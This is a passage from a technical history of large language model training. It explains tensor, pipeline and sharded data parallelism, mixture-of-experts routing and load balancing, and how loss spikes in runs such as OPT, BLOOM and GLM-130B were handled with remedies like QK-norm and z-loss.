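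GeLU(XA)B = GeLU(XA₁)B₁ + GeLU(XA₂)B₂

Each GPU can compute its own term alone. The GPUs then add the two results in an all-reduce, which leaves each of them with the complete sum. Splitting A by rows instead would have required another exchange before the GeLU, because the GeLU of a sum is not the sum of the GeLUs. In the attention block, each GPU takes some of the heads. Each layer needs four all-reduces, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

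A GPT-3 training step on one 2,048-token text needs 384 all-reduces of 50 MB each. Links inside a server are fast enough to manage this. Shoeybi and colleagues trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 GPUs, with each copy of the model split across eight GPUs, and each GPU did 76% as much work as a single GPU training a small model. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used the same software to split a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers, each GPU ran at less than 5% of its peak speed.

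**Pipeline parallelism** gives each accelerator a group of consecutive layers, so data only has to move where one group ends and the next begins. If the whole batch goes through at once, only one accelerator works at any time while the others wait. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *GPipe*, divided the batch into micro-batches, so that the second accelerator can start on the first micro-batch while the first accelerator moves on to the next. Some waiting remains at the start and end of each pass. With K accelerators and M micro-batches, the idle share of the time is

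(K − 1) / (M + K − 1)

With eight accelerators, each is idle 88% of the time when the batch is a single micro-batch and 18% when it is split into 32. With 32 micro-batches, eight accelerators should therefore be 6.6 times as fast as one, and in a test with a Transformer they were about 6.3 times as fast. Pipeline parallelism also works over slow links. On GPUs without a fast interconnect, a Transformer trained 3.3 times as fast on eight accelerators as on two, compared with an ideal of 4 times.

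Pipeline parallelism saves less memory on activations than on parameters. Korthikanti and colleagues point out that with K accelerators, the first one has to start about K micro-batches before the gradient of the first micro-batch comes back. It therefore stores activations from about K micro-batches for 1/K of the layers, which take up about as much memory as the entire model's activations for one micro-batch.

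Large runs combined these methods. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues used tensor, pipeline and data parallelism together to run training steps of a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs at 52% of peak speed (*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, 2021).

### Sharding the training state: ZeRO and FSDP

Rajbhandari and colleagues, at Microsoft, started from data parallelism and removed its duplicate copies. An accelerator does not need every number at every moment. ZeRO divides what it can among the N accelerators, in three stages:

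| | Bytes per parameter on each accelerator | 7.5 billion parameters, N = 64 | 175 billion parameters, N = 1,024 | Data moved per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 16 | 120 GB | 2,800 GB | 1× |
| Stage 1: split Adam's averages and the master copy | 4 + 12/N | 31.4 GB | 702 GB | 1× |
| Stage 2: also split the gradients | 2 + 14/N | 16.6 GB | 352 GB | 1× |
| Stage 3: also split the 16-bit parameters | 16/N | 1.9 GB | 2.7 GB | 1.5× |

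Stages 1 and 2 need no more communication than ordinary data parallelism, which sends gradients around the cluster twice, once to add them up and once to give every accelerator the total. In stage 2, each accelerator receives the total only for its own share of the parameters, updates that share, and then sends the new parameters to the others instead of the gradients.

Stage 3 is the one that makes a model of GPT-3's size fit. PyTorch's version of it, Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), has become a common choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats FSDP and stage 3 as the same scheme:

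1. Before a layer's forward pass, the accelerators gather its parameters from one another. Each runs the layer on its own part of the batch and then discards the parameters it does not own.
2. In the backward pass, they gather the parameters again and compute gradients.
3. They add up the gradients, and each accelerator keeps the total for its own share only.

Stage 3 moves 1.5 times as much data because it sends parameters twice and gradients once. For GPT-3 in a 16-bit format, that is about 1 TB per accelerator per step, regardless of how much text the accelerator processes. At 50 GB/s, the transfer takes 21 seconds. An 80 GB GPU from 2020, running at half its peak speed, needs about 14 seconds of arithmetic for one 2,048-token text, so it would need at least two texts per step to avoid waiting for the transfer. Tensor parallelism's traffic, by contrast, grows with the number of tokens.

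In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues had each chip fetch the next layer's parameters while it was still computing the current layer, so that it spent less time waiting. Their image model reached 54.9% utilization.

The original ZeRO experiments used only the first two stages, along with a reduction in the memory used by activations. They ran a 100-billion-parameter model on 400 GPUs, more than ten times faster than earlier software could. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that stage 3 would fit a trillion parameters on 1,024 GPUs but that training would take more than a year, so compute had replaced memory as the tightest limit.

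Engineers disagreed about how well sharding scaled. Korthikanti and colleagues considered it less efficient than tensor and pipeline parallelism on large numbers of GPUs, and better suited to fine-tuning. *TorchTitan* (2024), which describes a PyTorch library for training language models, gives rough thresholds. FSDP alone is often enough up to 512 GPUs. Beyond that, engineers add tensor parallelism, usually within a single eight-GPU server, and above 4,192 GPUs they add pipeline parallelism as well. Sharding works better with Adam, which updates each parameter separately, than with newer optimizers such as Muon, which work on whole matrices.

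### Where the model changed to fit the hardware

These methods are systems engineering and, apart from rounding, do not change the function the model computes or the gradients it learns from. Their compute-equivalent gain is at most 1, and recomputation adds arithmetic. Yet a 175-billion-parameter model could not have been trained without some of them. This complicates Patel and Han's claim, because much of the work that made more compute usable in these years did not change the model.

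Sometimes developers did change the model. In a standard pre-norm layer, the feed-forward block works on the output of the attention block:

y = x + Attention(LN(x))

z = y + FeedForward(LN(y))

Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki, who trained the open model GPT-J in 2021, fed the same input to both blocks:

z = x + Attention(LN(x)) + FeedForward(LN(x))

With tensor parallelism, each GPU can now add its partial results from both blocks, so the GPUs need one all-reduce instead of two. The program can also merge some of the matrix multiplications into larger ones, which accelerators run more efficiently. However, a feed-forward block can no longer use the attention result from its own layer, only those from earlier layers.

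Google used parallel layers in PaLM (2022), a model with 540 billion parameters. According to Djolonga and colleagues, also at Google, the parallel layers made training 15% faster with no loss of quality. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) cites the same 15% speedup for Wang's own software, with similar loss curves early in training. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) found no measurable harm either. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) measured text generation rather than training, and found that a version of PaLM with ordinary serial layers took 14% longer per step.

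In *First Attentions Last*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2025) later found that parallel layers caused a small loss of quality. They trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters on four GPUs joined by slow links, and parallel layers cut training from 13.2 days to 8.6. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was only 0.3% higher, at 17.80 instead of 17.75. The average score on a set of language tasks fell from 48.5 to 45.9, but this is weak evidence because models this small score close to guessing on several of the tasks. Kim and colleagues were also promoting a rival design, which gives every feed-forward block the output of the first attention layer. It trained as fast as parallel layers and reached a perplexity of 17.55.

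The time saved depends heavily on the hardware. Communication took up to 80.6% of the training time on Kim's slowly connected GPUs, so removing half of the all-reduces helped far more there than on Google's machines. Parallel layers are no more efficient per FLOP and may be slightly less so, but developers adopted them because training runs finished sooner.

Other adjustments were smaller. Djolonga and colleagues removed some of the constants, called biases, that layers add to their outputs, which raised utilization by 3% without hurting quality. Pope and colleagues padded PaLM from 48 attention heads to 64 so that the heads would divide evenly among 64 chips. This added 18 billion parameters and lowered utilization by 3%, but the more even split more than made up for the loss.

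### What 2026 runs still use

Wojdyla's 535-billion-parameter run of September 2026 used the same mixed precision, and so the same 16 bytes per parameter. His team first planned a 360-billion-parameter model, the largest that would fit in one rack with FSDP alone. To train a larger model, they kept FSDP for most of the parameters outside the experts and used expert parallelism, which leaves each expert on its own accelerator, for the rest.

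FSDP could not scale to the larger model because it gathers a whole layer at a time. A layer's parameters and activations can exceed one accelerator's memory even when the cluster has enough in total, and gathering them from other racks is slow.

A smaller model can fit on one accelerator. The largest model in *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) has 3 billion parameters. At 16 bytes each, they would take 48 GB without sharding, about a quarter of the memory of one accelerator in Wojdyla's cluster, so engineers could train such a model there with data parallelism alone. Researchers are still working on pipeline parallelism. *A Readiness-Driven Runtime for Pipeline-Parallel Training under Runtime Variability* (2026), for example, deals with pipelines whose stages do not always take the same time.

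## Mixture of experts: more parameters without more arithmetic, 2017–2022

Sharding let developers store larger models, but it did not reduce the arithmetic. A dense model uses every parameter for every token, so doubling the parameters doubles the arithmetic. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models such as Beam use only some of their parameters for each token, so they can grow without a proportional increase in arithmetic.

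Mixture of experts dates from 1991, when Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton combined several small networks using a gating network that set how much each contributed. Their mixture was the whole model, but between 2017 and 2022, researchers at Google used mixtures as layers inside much larger language models.

### The layer

An MoE layer takes the place of a feed-forward block. It contains N feed-forward networks, E_1 to E_N, which have the same shape but different parameters. These are the experts. A router, usually a single matrix W, chooses among them separately for each token vector x:

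1. Multiply x by W to get one logit per expert: h = Wx.
2. Turn the logits into probabilities with a softmax: p_i = e^(h_i) / Σ_j e^(h_j).
3. Pick the k experts with the highest probabilities and run only those (top-k routing).
4. Add up their outputs, weighted by the probabilities: y = Σ p_i E_i(x), over the k chosen experts.

Some versions rescale the k weights to add up to 1. Step 3 has no useful gradient, because a small change in a logit usually doesn't change which experts are chosen, so the router learns through the weights in step 4. If a chosen expert's output helps lower the loss, the gradient update raises its p_i. Experts that the router did not choose get no gradient from that token.

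Half of the 64 layers in GLaM, a Google language model (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021), are MoE layers, each with 64 experts and k = 2. Each expert consists of two matrices of 8,192 × 32,768 numbers, or 537 million parameters in total.

| | Parameters stored | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in one MoE layer | 34.4 billion | 1.07 billion |
| Experts in all 32 MoE layers | 1,100 billion | 34.4 billion |
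| Rest of the model | 62 billion | 62 billion |
| Whole model | 1.16 trillion | 96.6 billion |

Doubling the number of experts to 128 would double the parameters each MoE layer stores, but the layer would still use 1.07 billion per token, plus half a million more in the router. In a smaller version of GLaM, increasing the number of experts from 32 to 256 raised the stored parameters from 20 billion to 105 billion, but raised those used per token only from 1.878 billion to 1.886 billion.

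Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic but need more memory and communication. Training with Adam takes 16 bytes per parameter, so the experts of one GLaM layer would fill seven 80 GB GPUs. (Google used Adafactor, an optimizer that needs less memory.) Gathering the whole layer on every chip, as FSDP does, would move all 64 experts even though each token uses only two. Expert parallelism instead sends the tokens to the experts in an all-to-all exchange, in which each accelerator sends different data to every other. A second exchange returns the results.

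### Uneven load

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, put an MoE layer between two LSTM layers. Their largest model had 131,072 experts with 137 billion parameters. The router used noisy top-k gating, which adds random noise to the logits before picking the k largest:

H_i = (xW)_i + ε_i × softplus((xV)_i)

where ε_i is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, V is a second learned matrix that controls how much noise each expert gets, and softplus is a smooth function that keeps the amount positive.

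Without a correction, the router came to send far more tokens to a few experts than to the rest. An expert that gets more tokens learns faster, and the router then picks it even more often. In a model with 256 experts, the busiest one received 17.8 times the average load. On a cluster, this imbalance causes hardware problems as well as learning problems, because the other chips have to wait for the busiest one, which may also run out of memory.

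Shazeer and colleagues added two penalties to the training loss. One penalizes differences in the experts' total weights over a batch, and the other penalizes differences in the number of tokens they receive. A count of tokens has no gradient, so the second penalty instead uses the probability that each expert would be chosen if the noise were drawn again. With both penalties, the busiest expert received 1.14 times the average load, and perplexity fell from 39.8 to 35.6.

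Splitting a batch among many experts also leaves each with few tokens. If a chip processes b tokens and the router picks k of n experts for each token, each expert gets about kb/n tokens. With 1,000 tokens, 256 experts and k = 4, that is about 16, too few to justify loading the expert's parameters. Shazeer and colleagues pooled the tokens from all d chips, so each expert received about kbd/n. Engineers could then add experts and chips in proportion and keep the work per chip constant.

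On a benchmark of a billion words of news text, the best earlier LSTM had reached a perplexity of 34.7. An MoE model reached 34.1 with 6% of the arithmetic per word, and a larger one reached 28.0 with about the same arithmetic as the LSTM. On 100 billion words, a model with 65,536 experts had 39% lower perplexity than an LSTM that used the same amount of arithmetic, though doubling the number of experts again raised perplexity. The smaller MoE models used the GPUs less fully, mostly running at 0.74–0.90 TFLOP/s per GPU, compared with 1.07–1.29 for the dense baselines.

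### Expert capacity and all-to-all traffic

*GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) moved the mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer into the Transformer, replacing every other feed-forward block with one and sending each token to at most two experts. The largest model it reported in full had 600 billion parameters, with 2,048 experts in each MoE layer, and translated 100 languages into English.

The array sizes in a TPU program must be set before it runs, but the number of tokens that a router sends to each expert varies from batch to batch. Lepikhin and colleagues therefore gave every expert a fixed capacity. If both experts chosen for a token were full, the token skipped the layer and passed unchanged along the residual connection.

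The 600-billion-parameter model trained in four days on 2,048 TPU cores, or 22 core-years. A dense model with 2.3 billion parameters took six weeks on the same number of cores, or 235 core-years, and translated worse, with an average BLEU score of 36.9 against 44.3. The MoE model did less arithmetic, but that explains only a small part of this tenfold difference in core-years. Du and colleagues put its active parameters at 1.5 billion, about two-thirds of the dense model's, and both models processed roughly a trillion tokens. Most of the difference must have come from how the two runs used their chips. The dense model had 96 layers, which its engineers split across chips with pipeline parallelism.

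All-to-all traffic between cores became the new constraint. If each core in a flat grid of D TPU cores sends a fixed amount of data, the total grows in proportion to D. Each piece crosses about √D links, and the number of links also grows in proportion to D, so the time grows in proportion to D × √D / D = √D. In a test, going from 16 to 2,048 cores made the all-to-all exchange take 9 times as long, slightly less than the predicted 11. In the translation model, going from 128 to 2,048 experts raised the exchange's share of the time for an MoE layer and its neighbor from 16% to 36%. Each core did about as much useful arithmetic as before but took 1.7 times as long.

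Numerical instability was a further difficulty. Lepikhin and colleagues trained in FP32 throughout to avoid it. They also tried a trillion-parameter model with BF16 activations, but left out its results because it had so many numerical problems.

### One expert per token

Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, reduced k, the number of experts that process each token, to 1. The router can still learn, because the layer multiplies the chosen expert's output by p_i, the router's probability for that expert, and the gradient reaches the router through that factor. Shazeer and colleagues had suspected that a router had to compare at least two experts to learn. With one expert per token, each expert needs half as much room for tokens as with two, and the chips exchange less data.

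Their formula for the room is

expert capacity = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

For a batch of 1,048,576 tokens, 64 experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert can take 20,480 tokens. If the router sends an expert 24,000, the layer drops the last 3,520. It does no work on these dropped tokens, and the residual connection carries them to the next layer. With a higher capacity factor, the layer drops fewer tokens, but the program reserves memory and arithmetic for every slot, including the empty ones. Even when the router spreads tokens equally across the experts, a factor of 1.25 leaves a fifth of the slots empty. In these experiments the layers typically dropped fewer than 1% of tokens.

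To keep the load even, they used a single penalty, simpler than the two from 2017:

load-balancing loss = α × N × Σ_i f_i × P_i

Here f_i is the fraction of the batch's tokens that went to expert i, P_i is the average probability the router gave expert i, and α is 0.01. With a perfectly even load, every f_i and P_i equals 1/N, the sum is 1/N, and the penalty is 0.01. If the router sends everything to one of 64 experts with full confidence, the penalty is 0.64. The fractions f_i have no gradient, so the gradient flows only through P_i and lowers an expert's probability in proportion to how many tokens it received.

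Fedus and colleagues compared their models with T5, a family of dense Google models. A Switch model with 64 experts used the same FLOPs per token as the 223-million-parameter T5-Base and matched its performance in a seventh of the training time. The same Switch model was 2.5 times as fast at reaching the performance of T5-Large, which uses 3.5 times as many FLOPs per token. The second comparison is the fairer estimate of the gain, because a developer with a larger budget could also improve a dense model by making it bigger.

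The largest Switch Transformer, Switch-C, had 1.6 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts per layer. On the same compute budget, it reached a given loss four times as fast as the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL. Switch-XXL had 395 billion parameters but used the same FLOPs per token as T5-XXL. After 500,000 steps, its loss was 1.008, compared with 1.095 for T5-XXL.

These gains in pretraining did not fully carry over to other tasks. After further training on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, Switch-XXL scored 87.5 and T5 scored 89.3, but Switch-XXL had been pretrained on only about half as much text.

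### Unstable routing

MoE models diverged more often than dense ones. A Switch model with 32 experts trained in BF16 diverged early, with a loss of 3.78 compared with 1.72 in FP32. Fedus and colleagues converted the router's inputs to FP32, computed the probabilities, and converted the results back to BF16 before the chips exchanged data. Training was then as stable as in FP32 and 20% faster, the same speed as BF16 alone. Reducing the scale of the random initial weights tenfold also helped.

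That was enough for Switch-C, which had no instability. Switch-XXL was sometimes unstable, and Fedus and colleagues did not train it for the full million steps. Switch-XXL had a quarter of Switch-C's parameters but did about seven times as much arithmetic per text, so the instability came with more computation, not more stored parameters.

Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022), in *ST-MoE*, studied the problem on a mid-sized model, because small models rarely diverged and large ones cost too much to train repeatedly. Four of six ordinary runs were stable. Several changes made all three test runs stable but raised the loss. Replacing the gated feed-forward blocks with simpler ones raised it from 1.755 to 1.849, and tightening the limit on each parameter update raised it to 4.206. The exception was a new penalty on large router logits, the router z-loss:

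L_z = (1/B) × Σ_tokens (log Σ_j e^(h_j))²

where B is the number of tokens. Zoph and colleagues multiplied it by 0.001 before adding it to the training loss. With it, all three runs were stable and the loss was slightly lower, at 1.741.

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss does not stop the logits from drifting up. The weighted penalty is 0.017 when all 64 logits are 0 and 17.5 when they are all 128, far more than the rest of the loss.

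Zoph and colleagues blamed rounding. Between 128 and 256, neighboring BF16 numbers are 1 apart. If one logit is 128.5 and ten others are 128, the first expert should get a probability of 0.142, but its logit rounds to 128 and all eleven get 0.091. Clipping large logits would not help, since the rounding has already happened. This explanation is less convincing for a router that computes in FP32, where errors this large appear only when logits reach the millions, although the activations that feed the router were still in BF16.

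Three stable runs out of three are also weak evidence. If each run had a two-thirds chance of being stable without any fix, all three would be stable about 30% of the time. Two later results give the z-loss more support. Zoph and colleagues used it to train a 269-billion-parameter model that did three times as much arithmetic per text as Switch-XXL. *OLMoE* (2024), which introduced an open MoE model, compared training with and without the z-loss and found fewer spikes and a lower loss with it, though throughput was about 2% lower.

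The 269-billion-parameter model used about as many FLOPs as a dense model with 32 billion parameters. It scored 91.2 on SuperGLUE, against a previous best of 90.9, but Zoph and colleagues did not train a dense model with the same number of FLOPs to compare it with. They made that comparison at a smaller size, where the MoE model scored 87.4 and the dense one 85.1. The MoE model was better on every task except the two with the fewest training examples, where it overfitted.

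Some earlier advice changed when training used eight times as much compute as the Switch experiments. Two experts per token were slightly better than one, and the extra routing no longer slowed training noticeably. Raising the capacity factor from 1.25 to 2.0 improved quality by about a tenth as much as tripling the size of a dense model, but made each of the largest model's training steps take 14% longer.

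### Why most large models stayed dense

For several years, few developers outside Google built their largest models this way. Du and colleagues noted at the end of 2021 that MoE was not yet common in language processing. Their figures, with more recent ones from Deng (2026), in *From Mixtral to Kimi K3*, and Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, show how the designs compare:

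| Model | Year | Parameters stored | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (dense) | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| GShard | 2020 | 600 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Switch-C | 2021 | 1.6 trillion | 1.5 billion |
| Gopher (dense) | 2021 | 280 billion | 280 billion |
| Megatron-530B (dense) | 2021 | 530 billion | 530 billion |
| GLaM | 2021 | 1.2 trillion | 96.6 billion |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2024 | 47 billion | 13 billion |
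| Trinity Large | 2026 | 400 billion | 13 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

The first trillion-parameter MoE models did less than 1% of GPT-3's arithmetic per token, so they were weak evidence of whether the design would work at GPT-3's level of compute. They were also encoder-decoder models, unlike GPT-3. GLaM was the first strong test of the design in a model of GPT-3's type. It averaged 68.1 on 29 language tasks with a few worked examples in the prompt, compared with GPT-3's 65.2, and took about a third of the energy to train. But the two models had different training text and ran on different chips, so the energy saving can't be attributed to the design alone.

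Fedus and colleagues attributed the slow adoption of MoE models to the success of scaling up dense models, helped by chips and software that had developed around dense matrix multiplication, and to the fact that MoE models were complicated, hard to train and heavy on communication. MoE models were also awkward to run after training, because a server has to hold all the experts in memory even if each token needs only a few. When they trained a dense model with a twentieth of the parameters to imitate an MoE model, it kept only about 30% of the gain in quality.

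In 2024, Meta still chose a dense design for its largest Llama 3 model, which had 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) notes that Llama 3 outperformed MoE models such as Mixtral, and describes the trade-offs in efficiency and stability at scale as unresolved. The 405-billion-parameter model does about 30 times as much arithmetic per token as Mixtral 8x7B, so the comparison was not at equal computation. Meta switched to MoE layers for Llama 4 in 2025, as *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) describes.

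By 2026 mixture of experts (MoE) had become the norm, at least among models with public weights; developers of closed models rarely publish their designs. According to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*, every major open-weight model released at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 uses MoE. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a router still picks the top k experts for each token, but the experts are smaller and more numerous, and newer software processes every token instead of dropping those that exceed an expert's capacity. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, picks 16 of 896 experts in almost every layer. DeepSeek's models did much to establish this style.

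Dense models remain common at smaller sizes. In *The MoE-ification of the Open Model Ecosystem*, written for the cloud provider DigitalOcean, Skelton (2026) advises most mid-sized companies to run a dense model, because an MoE model's large memory footprint is worthwhile only when the GPUs are busy.

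## Loss spikes and untunable runs, 2021–2024

While Google was building mixture-of-experts models, other groups tried to match GPT-3 with dense models. OpenAI had published little about GPT-3's training, so each group had to discover for itself the difficulties of training a model with more than 100 billion parameters. Three of them wrote detailed accounts: Meta, which trained OPT-175B; BigScience, a research collaboration that trained the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM; and Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, which trained GLM-130B. All three used learning-rate warmup and gradient clipping but still had runs that diverged.

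### Runs above 100 billion parameters

Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 GPUs from November 2021 to January 2022. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. The loss also diverged, though the paper does not report how often. When it did, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate.

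OPT's engineers trained it in FP16 with automatic loss scaling. When training diverged, the scaling constant crashed to zero and the activations in the last layer shot up, so the engineers restarted from checkpoints where the constant was still at least 1 and after which the activations shrank. Early in the run they cut the gradient-clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped. They also tried plain gradient descent in place of Adam, but switched back when the loss soon stopped improving.

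At 147 TFLOP/s per GPU, the highest speed Meta reported, the run's 4.3 × 10^23 FLOPs would have taken about 34 days, but the run lasted 63 calendar days. *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the run and its 114-page logbook, estimates that the job was running between 52% and 59% of the time. The true share was probably a little higher, because the GPUs did not always reach that speed. The estimate does not separate time lost to hardware failures from time lost to divergences.

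BigScience had its worst trouble before the main run, when its trial runs with 104 billion parameters, in FP16 on older GPUs, diverged beyond recovery. Changing the clipping threshold, Adam's settings or the weight decay (which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero) did not help. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* by Bekman and Foreman (2024) shows loss curves from these trials in which each restart made a little progress before diverging again. They blame FP16 and training data that contained a lot of garbage.

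For the final run, BigScience switched to BF16, used much cleaner data, and added a layer normalization right after the embedding, the table that gives each token its first vector. The loss spiked once during the run and recovered in 200 steps. Because BigScience made all three changes together, it is hard to know which mattered most. *BLOOM* (2022) suggests that BF16 may have made the extra normalization unnecessary. The team kept the normalization to avoid instability, although their experiments had shown that it hurt performance on tasks given without examples.

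Hardware failures caused little disruption to BLOOM's training. One or two of its 384 GPUs failed each week, but spare machines took over automatically and the team saved a checkpoint every three hours. Trials and other preparation used a lot of computing, however. The final run produced only about 37% of the project's computing emissions, and the rest came from other work such as intermediate training runs and evaluation.

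The GLM-130B team saw more than 30 trial runs fail at this scale. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain in *GLM-130B* that they stayed with FP16 because BF16 used about 15% more memory in their tests and older GPUs did not support it. FP16 cannot store numbers above 65,504. In the large model with pre-norm, values on the residual path exceeded this limit in the deeper layers, and attention scores also grew until they overflowed.

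Post-norm keeps the residual path bounded, but the ordinary version did not train stably either. The team finally used DeepNorm, a variant that multiplies the residual path by a constant α before adding the block's output:

x → LN(αx + F(x)), with α = √(2N)

N is the number of layers, so α was about 11.8 for GLM-130B's 70 layers. The team also divided the starting weights of the feed-forward blocks and part of the attention blocks by 11.8. At the start of training, each block therefore changes its input only slightly, and the normalization stops the sum from growing with depth.

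That left the embedding, whose gradient was often several orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers early in training. A jump in the gradient usually came a few steps before a collapse. Zeng and colleagues replaced each embedding vector e with

0.1 × e + 0.9 × stop(e)

where stop() passes a value forward but blocks its gradient. The result still equals e, but only a tenth of the gradient reaches the embedding. This removed most of the spikes. The final run, on 400 billion tokens, diverged three times at a late stage, and shrinking the embedding gradient further helped to stabilize it.

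Google trained PaLM in BF16 and still had loss spikes, so FP16 cannot be their only cause. According to *Initialization of Large Language Models via Reparameterization to Mitigate Loss Spikes* (2024), Google's engineers restarted training from an earlier checkpoint and skipped the batches that might have caused the spike.

### What the remedies cost

Rolling back a run discards all the training done since the restored checkpoint. *K2-Horizon* gives unusually complete figures on this. The 375-billion-parameter model was rolled back past its latest checkpoint 40 times during pretraining, and the longest rollback covered 4,217 steps. At 33.6 million tokens per step, that is 141 billion tokens, about a third of the tokens used to train GLM-130B.

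Restarting from a recent checkpoint does not always get a run past a loss spike. At one point in that run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The software resumed from a checkpoint shortly before the spike, but five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there or within the next four steps. The run got past this point only after the team went back to step 196,000. Further spikes followed, and the software resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before another longer rollback ended them. Frequent checkpoints limit the damage from a hardware failure, but not from an instability that began before the last checkpoint. They are still worth having. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a developer that lost substantial progress in its early runs and saved checkpoints more often when it trained a 123-billion-parameter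 model a month later.

Skipping data does little harm if a particular batch is to blame. Bekman and Foreman think spikes usually come from badly shuffled or uncleaned text, but the batch just before a spike often looks normal, they add, because the problem may have been developing for many steps. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) tested skipping on small models in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*. When they skipped the batches that triggered spikes and restored the optimizer's earlier state, they only delayed the spikes. Ignoring the tokens with the highest loss, as few as 0.2% of the total, removed the visible spikes but made the model learn less well.

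Some developers now skip updates that coincide with a loss spike and reuse the data later. During training of the 300-billion-parameter model Ling, described in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the software cancelled any such update and put the same text back into later batches at random. The Ling team distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can lower benchmark scores close to the level of random guessing. They found it difficult to eliminate spikes altogether.

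Lowering the learning rate usually restores stability, but if the rate falls below the best value, the model learns less from the same tokens. Someone also has to watch the run and lower the rate by hand, as engineers did for OPT.

Researchers still disagree about why loss spikes happen. They have proposed rounding error, the curvature of the loss and, in mixture-of-experts models, unstable routing. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists the cause of spikes in large runs as an open problem. But teams have identified two quantities that grow until training fails, and engineers can build in a fix for each from the start.

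### Attention logits and QK-norm

An attention logit is the score for a query q and a key k of length d, z = (q · k) / √d. Dividing by √d keeps the logits from being too large at the start of training, but the matrices that produce the queries and keys can grow later. If both matrices double, the logits quadruple, and large logits make the softmax gradients nearly zero, which the division was meant to prevent.

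Google's researchers ran into this problem with ViT-22B, the 22-billion-parameter image model that also used parallel layers. Their cure, now known as QK-norm, was to apply layer normalization to the queries and keys first:

z = (LN(q) · LN(k)) / √d

Without the learned scale and shift, a normalized vector has length √d. The dot product of two such vectors is at most d, so the logit is at most √d, or 8 when d is 64. The query and key matrices can still grow, but the logits no longer grow with them. The learned scale lets the model raise this limit if larger logits are useful.

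Developers still turn to QK-norm when other remedies fail. While training the open 32-billion-parameter model Marin, engineers adjusted the gradient clipping and skipped unusually large updates, with little effect. The loss then spiked and did not return to its earlier level. According to *Marin 32B Spike Fixing*, skipping the step that triggered the spike did not help, and switching to the Muon optimizer worked only for a while. The team then added QK-norm to the model and continued training.

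### Output logits and z-loss

The model's output logits y can drift as well. The softmax gives token i the probability

p_i = e^(y_i) / Z, where Z = Σ_j e^(y_j)

Taking logarithms gives log p_i = y_i − log Z. If log Z is 0, each logit is exactly the log of its probability. The ordinary loss does nothing to keep log Z near 0, for the same reason that it lets router logits drift. The PaLM team saw the output logits move away from the log probabilities and added a penalty, the z-loss:

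total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (log Z)², with λ = 10^−4

Zoph and colleagues used the same expression for their router logits. For a vocabulary of 32,101 tokens, log Z is 10.4 if every logit is 0, so the penalty is 0.01. If every logit drifts down to −100, log Z is about −90 and the penalty is 0.8, a substantial addition to a loss of 2 or 3.

Many training recipes have since adopted the output z-loss. Chen and colleagues point out that the latest Marin recipe, from 2026, still includes it, and that results got substantially worse when Marin's developers removed it.

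### Reproducing the failures in small models

Both fixes were hard to study at the scale where the trouble appeared, because every experiment would have been another enormous run. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced the same two failures in small Transformers, some with only a few million parameters, by training them at much higher learning rates than usual.

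Their models resembled GPT-2 and trained for 100,000 steps on web text. For each size they tried seven peak learning rates from 3 × 10^−4 to 0.3, a thousandfold range, and measured how much a poor choice hurt:

sensitivity = average over learning rates of [min(final loss, starting loss) − best loss]

Taking the minimum keeps a run whose loss diverged to infinity from dominating the average. A model that trains about equally well at all seven learning rates has a sensitivity near zero.

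Without QK-norm, larger models diverged at lower learning rates, so a recipe that worked on a small model could fail on a large one. With QK-norm, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3. Larger models were still more sensitive to the learning rate, and adding layers raised that sensitivity faster than widening them did.

In a model with 2.4 million parameters and a learning rate of 0.1, the output logits became very negative towards the end of training, whereas the attention logits caused problems earlier. Without weight decay, the output logits had this problem in models of every size, and z-loss fixed it. Weight decay also helped in the larger models.

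Wortsman and colleagues also tried the harder task of using small runs to predict a failure in a larger one. They recorded the largest attention logit in the first layer after 2,000 steps and found that every run where it exceeded 10,000 diverged. They then fitted a curve to its growth with model size. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve crossed 10,000 at the next size up, 4.8 billion parameters. That model diverged when they trained it, with a maximum logit close to the prediction.

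They then tested the threshold by forcing the attention logits of a 10-million-parameter model to chosen sizes. The loss got worse when the logits reached about 1,000. At 10,000, it was worse than the loss of a model with no attention or feed-forward layers.

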